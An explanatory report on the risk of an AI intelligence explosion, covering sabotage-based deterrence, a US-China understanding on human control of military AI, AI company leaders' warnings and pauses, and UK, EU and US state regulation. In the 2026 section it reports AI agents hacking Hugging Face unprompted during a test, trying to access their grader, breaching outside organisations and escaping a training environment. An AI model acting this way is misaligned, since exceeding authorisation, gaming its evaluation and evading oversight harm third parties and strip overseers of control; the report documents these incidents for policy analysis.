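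Progress on the committee is harder to confirm. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the law's instruction to create it, but that doesn't show that the instruction had been carried out. By late November no announcement of a meeting or findings had been found. Defence committees often work in private, so this is only weak evidence of delay. The report to Congress will be a better test. If it includes a judgement of how likely an intelligence explosion is, the Pentagon will have assessed the idea.

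### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Schmidt returned to the subject in March 2025 with a proposal much more ambitious than his commission's. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that supplied the Pentagon. They argued that the threat of sabotage could stop any state from seizing sole control of superintelligence. The argument runs as follows:

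1. AI systems that do AI research could compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year, and the process could continue into an intelligence explosion.
2. A state that controlled the result could overpower its rivals. A state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
3. They can act before it finishes. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, in the last resort, bomb data centres.
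4. Large data centres are hard to hide and to protect, so sabotage is easier than defence.
5. Each government expects such a response and so refrains from a bid for dominance.

They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claimed that the leading powers were already in it. To keep it stable, they suggested that governments explain in advance which projects would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and models from terrorists. They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would notice it and might attack.

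The argument explains why a government might hold back without trusting its rivals. But it requires those rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. A missile launch is a distinct event, while an intelligence explosion might begin on the same computers a company uses to serve its customers. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and it is unclear how large that part should be before a foreign government intervenes. Zweibelson notes that AGI research gives off no radiation, though for now it requires specialists, large computing centres and a lot of power. These would reveal a large project, but not necessarily whether its AI had begun to improve itself.

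A government that strikes too early attacks another country over an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits too long, the new system may already exist in several places. Destroying one data centre would not erase copies elsewhere or what the researchers had learned, so sabotage might only delay the project. Hopkins foresaw this difficulty, which is why he expected rivals to keep attacking whatever the machine needed in order to improve.

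The new scheme also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, and as long as nobody attacks, they can wait. Under the new scheme a state would have to act first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power, and each side might worry that if it waited, it would lose its last chance to act. Zweibelson thought an approaching AGI might be the only emerging threat that some governments could see as justifying a nuclear first strike. Mitre and Predd added that beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, so governments might fight over an intelligence explosion that would never happen.

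Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intended covert sabotage to keep a dispute below that level. But if the target mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, it won't learn that continuing is risky, and if the attacker reveals itself, the target may retaliate. The scheme would be more credible if governments agreed beforehand on what they were forbidden to build and how to check. It would then resemble an arms control agreement enforced by sabotage. No government is known to have adopted the scheme as doctrine.

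### An oral understanding on human control

President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that "SI" should not be autonomous in major military actions. "SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name since September for what American law calls artificial intelligence. The understanding therefore covers ordinary AI systems, whether or not superintelligence ever exists.

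According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Frudd reports that the White House did not reply to a request for more detail. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, put their names to a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought, so the leaders were willing to put some military commitments in writing.

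An earlier agreement between the two countries was narrower but better documented. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as Schmidt's commission had recommended. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. The 2026 understanding extends human involvement to military decisions in general, but is known mainly from Bessent's account. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, so he was well placed to know what had been agreed.

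The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the competition over AI and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The understanding therefore addresses the danger that Chinese writers call the battlefield singularity but not recursive self-improvement, since a person could approve every attack while AI systems designed their successors in a civilian laboratory.

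The understanding is vague even on its own subject. Bessent did not explain what makes an action "major" or whether a person must make the decision or merely confirm it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions must remain with people.

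## What did company leaders know, and why did they build it anyway?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about the dangers of advanced AI before their companies had anything to sell, and some of them wrote about self-improving machines. Governments mostly encountered that idea briefly, while considering other subjects such as nanotechnology. These founders saw it as a reason to start a company, because they expected somebody to build such machines anyway and thought it should be somebody careful. By the end of November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits on how far or how fast AI improves, while both companies kept working on more capable models.

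### Before the products

Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008. Two years later he and Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference that the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. They wanted money for a company that would build general AI. They founded DeepMind that year with Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel's fund became one of its first investors. In an online interview in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind produced its first well-known result, a program that learned to play Atari games, two years after that interview.

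Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to press reports at the time, the founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google did not publicly name the board's members, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever restrained anybody.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post a few weeks later he asked governments to regulate it and suggested, among other things, that self-improving software should need a person's intervention before each new round of improvement. So Altman understood Good's loop, and had proposed a way to control it, in the same year that he and Elon Musk founded OpenAI.

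Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the dispute made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first.

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk about a "hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid intelligence explosion. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all of OpenAI's research might help someone unscrupulous start one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and Musk agreed. OpenAI later stopped publishing how it builds its best models, though by then it also had commercial reasons.

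Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he entered the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research, and soon saw serious risks as well. By 2016 he was working on those risks, and the paper with the cleaning robot, which the White House quoted that year, came out of this work.

### The founders' reasons

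Altman makes the oldest argument for building in his email, that if nobody can stop the technology, the only question left is who gets there first. Amodei (2026) makes a similar case in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that staying out deprives people of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

This may well be true for one company deciding alone, but the founders' own decisions helped make it true. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not be first. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. Within thirteen years of its founding, DeepMind had at least three serious rivals, all started by people who had warned about the technology. Nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without them, but it might have been nearly as fast,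 because Google had the money and the researchers.

Amodei relies more on a different argument. He says the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce the danger from other companies' models as well as its own by showing that safe practices are compatible with commercial success. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain that to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

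Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one to better safety practices and one to superintelligence. The first race doesn't justify the second if even the best available practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes they are. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not explain how the company would find that out in time.

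The most personal reason for building AI is its potential benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths, which is a serious argument against stopping but a weaker one against slowing down. Amodei says an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

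### From the extinction statement to the superintelligence divisions

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though it did not commit the signatories to any action. Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed it too, but the chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did not.

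OpenAI made a more specific promise that July, when it set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence and pledged to give it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a better test of what companies would accept, because it would have been legally binding. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their failures led to a catastrophe. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a stricter measure, a federal agency to license the most powerful systems.

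OpenAI objected that such rules should be national, and a company can sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. But Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no binding law. Anthropic asked for amendments. After the legislature made many of them, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, though it would also have applied to xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

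The large technology companies, by contrast, spent years playing down the dangers of superintelligence before they began pursuing it. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In a letter from the summer of 2025, reproduced in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but superintelligence was now in sight. He acknowledged in one sentence that it would raise "novel safety concerns".

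Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A few months earlier, Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage. Meta's stated aim was to give everyone a personal superintelligence, which would not amount to sole control.

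In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg used the founders' own warnings to criticize them. He could not understand why anyone who expected AI to take most jobs and make people largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future". He proposed spreading the technology widely so that no one holds too much power. This addresses the danger of a human tyrant, but it doesn't help if AI systems escape control, because there would then be more of them.

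Microsoft also changed course. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". In November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman, a few days after renegotiating a contract with OpenAI that had kept it from pursuing AGI by itself. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, which also decided to build superintelligence, though its founders feared it. He promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would stay within limits and serve people.

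### Letters, pauses and essays in 2026

Amodei began the year with a 38-page essay that warned of "real danger" from superhuman AI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The first large protest from inside the industry came in July, in the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". That month 1,134 staff signed it (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026), and by mid-September the count was above 1,300 (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). The signatories wanted the industry to slow down and the government to step in, and they deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

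In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They also tried to access the software that graded them.

Two companies then paused some of their training. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. Both companies were responding to their own systems' behaviour, and it is unclear whether the employees' letter added to the pressure.

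On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoed the letter's. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over computers across the whole internet.

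He had opposed calls for a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could do little with the time. Studying that year's weak models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wrote that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he changed his mind for convenience. But by his account, safety research also had to wait until companies had built systems capable of deception and cyberattacks.

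Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman replied that he agreed, and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let outside evaluators in.

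Musk wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about an intelligence explosion, which could happen entirely on a company's own computers. Hassabis also supported the proposal, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

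OpenAI paused again that month, this time the training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorised it to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

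The promise to give evaluators employee-like access is the clearest case of one leader's statement changing what another company did. It is good evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top, though weaker than it looked in September. Thezvi writes that both companies let evaluators in but gave them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### November 2026

An outside measurement supported Amodei's first reason. Researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They found that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Most of the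 gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone, so the finding falls well short of an intelligence explosion, but it does suggest that AI had begun to speed up AI development.

On 22 November Wang posted an essay that began "Superintelligence is arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model, Claude. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than that proof, so AI could soon do AI research by itself. He found it "hard to imagine" that people could control such self-improvement if nothing constrained it (quoted in News, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only remaining problem.

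Wang's inference is weak. The proof was still unverified when he wrote, as Common Dreams noted, and a person had worked on it with the machine. Mathematics also differs from AI research, which requires slow, expensive experiments and judgement about which results to believe. Wang partly allowed for this by listing experimentation among the remaining gaps.

The next day Wang wrote that he was proud of Meta's work on safety, including delaying Muse "for months". According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he added that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power for customers rather than self-improvement. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Meta was investing more in safety every day. Wang announced no new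 limit on his own division, and Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him.

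To measure progress towards a limit, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words (strictly, fragments of words) that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. The score is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text, which would help companies that don't trust each other. But it does not directly measure whether a model can do research or will follow instructions, which matter more for an intelligence explosion. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Here too,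 the statement came with a small change in conduct, as OpenAI started publishing its own scores even though they were commercially sensitive.

Amodei's second essay appeared the same day, with more detail. He proposed five principles for a law on the most capable models:

- Companies assess the risks before they train, use internally or release a new model.
- A government agency or a licensed third party tests the models, and the government can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
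- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
- Models above set levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security.

The fourth principle is the only one aimed directly at Good's loop. It resembles Altman's 2015 suggestion that a person should intervene in each round of self-improvement. Even if training took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations of models a year. But the wait would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last, and a company could still use its older models to improve new ones. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for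 AI Slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model from November to January 2027. It planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

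The company also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, with over a hundred more to follow. It began requiring tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also started testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable.

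These are the largest voluntary changes described in any of the 2026 essays, but the essay did not cause them. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The 14-day rule will probably change little, because it allows up to 26 generations a year and training a model takes far longer than two weeks. The rule exempts safety research, but Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research, and Amodei named nobody who would check that the company follows the rule.

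### The charge that doom is marketing

Many people suspect that company leaders talk about catastrophe to sell AI, since a technology that might end the world would have to be very powerful, and that attracts investors. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the warnings of Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September, were part of a media operation "designed to scare the public" and bring in burdensome regulation. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fear. Both men have an interest too, since a slowdown would hurt chip sales and the value of AI investments.

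The most detailed version of the charge relies on dates. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei led research, called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Tech Trenches lists further coincidences from 2026:

- On 4 June an Anthropic co-founder published an essay on AI that builds itself, three days after the company had confidentially filed to go public.
- On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.
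- On 30 November he announced the delay, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the last of these dates, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not have been the reason. The essay did move other companies' shares. In a paragraph about security, which also advertised Claude, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

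The timing is weak evidence that Amodei planned the essays around company events. Between the two essays, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of these events, so dates picked at random would probably have looked suspicious too. Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

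The main reply to the charge is that the fear came before the products. Legg in 2011 and Altman in early 2015 had no AI model to promote. The biggest sellers of AI, including Huang, Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also dismissed the danger for years, which one would not expect if fear sold AI. Altman spoke less of extinction as OpenAI's revenue grew. In 2023 he said he didn't think people would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties.

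The reply only partly answers the charge, because a founder can believe in a danger and also find it useful. Altman's fears in 2015 helped attract money and researchers to OpenAI, and Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. By his own account, caution is a commercial advantage. No document shows that a leader invented a danger he didn't believe in, but the leaders' early sincerity doesn't rule out calculation in their later warnings.

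Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not set the pace, even if his concern is genuine. Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. If Karpf is right, sincere executives need outside rules as much as cynical ones do. Amodei largely agrees, writing that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone.

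A company's lobbying is easier to judge than its leaders' sincerity. In mid-October, *Politico* reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model, and only if it could show an imminent danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Soon after the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Six weeks after the *Politico* report, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model during training, and he wanted a federal law that left states free to go further in most areas.

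Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the November essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. He suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

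## Which governments and international bodies have tried to manage the risk?

No government is known to have enacted a law like the one Amodei described in November 2026, with a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next. Several had already tried to manage the risk in other ways. Britain set up an institute to test the most capable models, the European Union required companies to assess the risk of losing control of them, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. The European rules and the state laws come closest to requiring anyone to act when AI begins to automate AI research, but even they leave most of the judgement to the companies.

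### Britain tests models but cannot demand them

In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, British ministers wrote near the end of the *National AI Strategy* that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from people's. They asked the Office for AI to coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, and promised to work with the security services on both narrow and general AI as a top-level security issue. The strategy covered the risk of machines escaping human control, but not the possibility that they might repeatedly improve themselves.

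In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a task force on the most advanced AI models. Ministers announced in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that Britain would host the first major international summit on AI safety. In a speech that October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call superintelligence. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

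The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration that imposed no duties. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* makes clear that officials had only encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made an unenforceable promise to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

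The task force became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests whether models can hack, help with chemical and biological weapons, act autonomously or evade control. Companies sometimes give it access to models before release, but it has no legal power to demand a model, inspect a company's internal systems, delay a release or make a company fix the problems it finds. Companies may well share more with the institute because it can't fine them. But they choose what to share and when, and the model that matters most for an intelligence explosion may be one that a company uses only for its own research.

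The Labour government that took office in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would consult on them "shortly". More than a year later no consultation had begun, a parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). In a written answer in January, a junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give a timetable. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* (2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords in July, the minister cited a bill on "regulation for growth".

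The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 again listed no frontier AI bill. A day later, ministers were refusing to back a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence but were exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Narayan had given the official reason for this restraint in February, saying that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use." Diplomacy may also have been a reason, since the *Guardian* reported in early 2025 that ministers had delayed their bill to align with the Trump administration. The official reason is sound for most AI. A medical regulator can check a program that reads X-rays, because it could do harm in the hospital where it is used. But if a model helps to design its successor, the point of use is the developer's own laboratory, which no hospital or banking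 regulator supervises. In the Commons in May, Narayan listed the government's three measures as the institute, a growing industry of AI auditors and regulation at the point of use. None of them requires a developer to tell the government that its models have started to do its research.

### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

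*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the dangers to consider. It also repeats the Bletchley declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control". The declaration was not binding, but some of its language entered law within a year. A recital only guides how courts and officials interpret the law. The duties are in *Article 55*, which requires companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

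A group of independent experts, with Yoshua Bengio among its chairs, turned these general duties into the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can use to show that they are obeying the law. Its safety chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and gives self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes. An earlier European expert group had dropped recursive self-improvement from its guidelines in 2019. Signatories to the 2025 code must always assess loss of control, along with three other risks that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

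For a company whose models are starting to do AI research, the code works like this:

1. The company must treat the ability to automate AI research, or to self-improve, as a possible source of systemic risk.
2. For loss of control, it must set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
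3. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
4. It must report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

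The code's main weakness is in the second step, which lets a company decide whether to tie one of its tiers to the automation of research and how high to set that tier. The third step is stronger than anything in British policy because it applies to development and use as well as release. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, within five days of learning that its model was involved.

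Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not listed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and prove in some other way that they do.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to take several steps:

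- It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
- If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, it can request safeguards. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
- It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

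The European Commission describes private technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use these powers where talks are not enough. This is a normal way to start enforcing a new law, but private talks make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the law has changed anything.

It is unclear how far these powers apply to models used only inside a laboratory. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Act regulates only models on the European market, so the code does not cover a model that a company trains and uses purely for its own AI research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research before they go on the market.

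The AI Act may still cover a model that its developer has not released. When a company builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the law normally treats the model as being on the market. The law makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A European laboratory would therefore find it difficult to claim the exception. An American company that used an unreleased model only on computers in the United States would have a much stronger case that the law does not apply. Even if the Commission won, withdrawing the model from the European market would not remove it from the company's own computers.

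### Three state laws

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. In September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. It penalises developers mainly for failing to publish or follow a safety plan, making false statements about risk, or failing to report an incident.

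SB 53 nevertheless covers developers' internal use of their models, which British rules do not and European rules may not. A large developer must explain in its published plan how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model will get around the people overseeing it. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

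"Catastrophic" refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. A model that doubled the speed of its developer's research would not count unless the developer connected the speedup to such an incident.

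The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators removed that prohibition, and the law came to resemble California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

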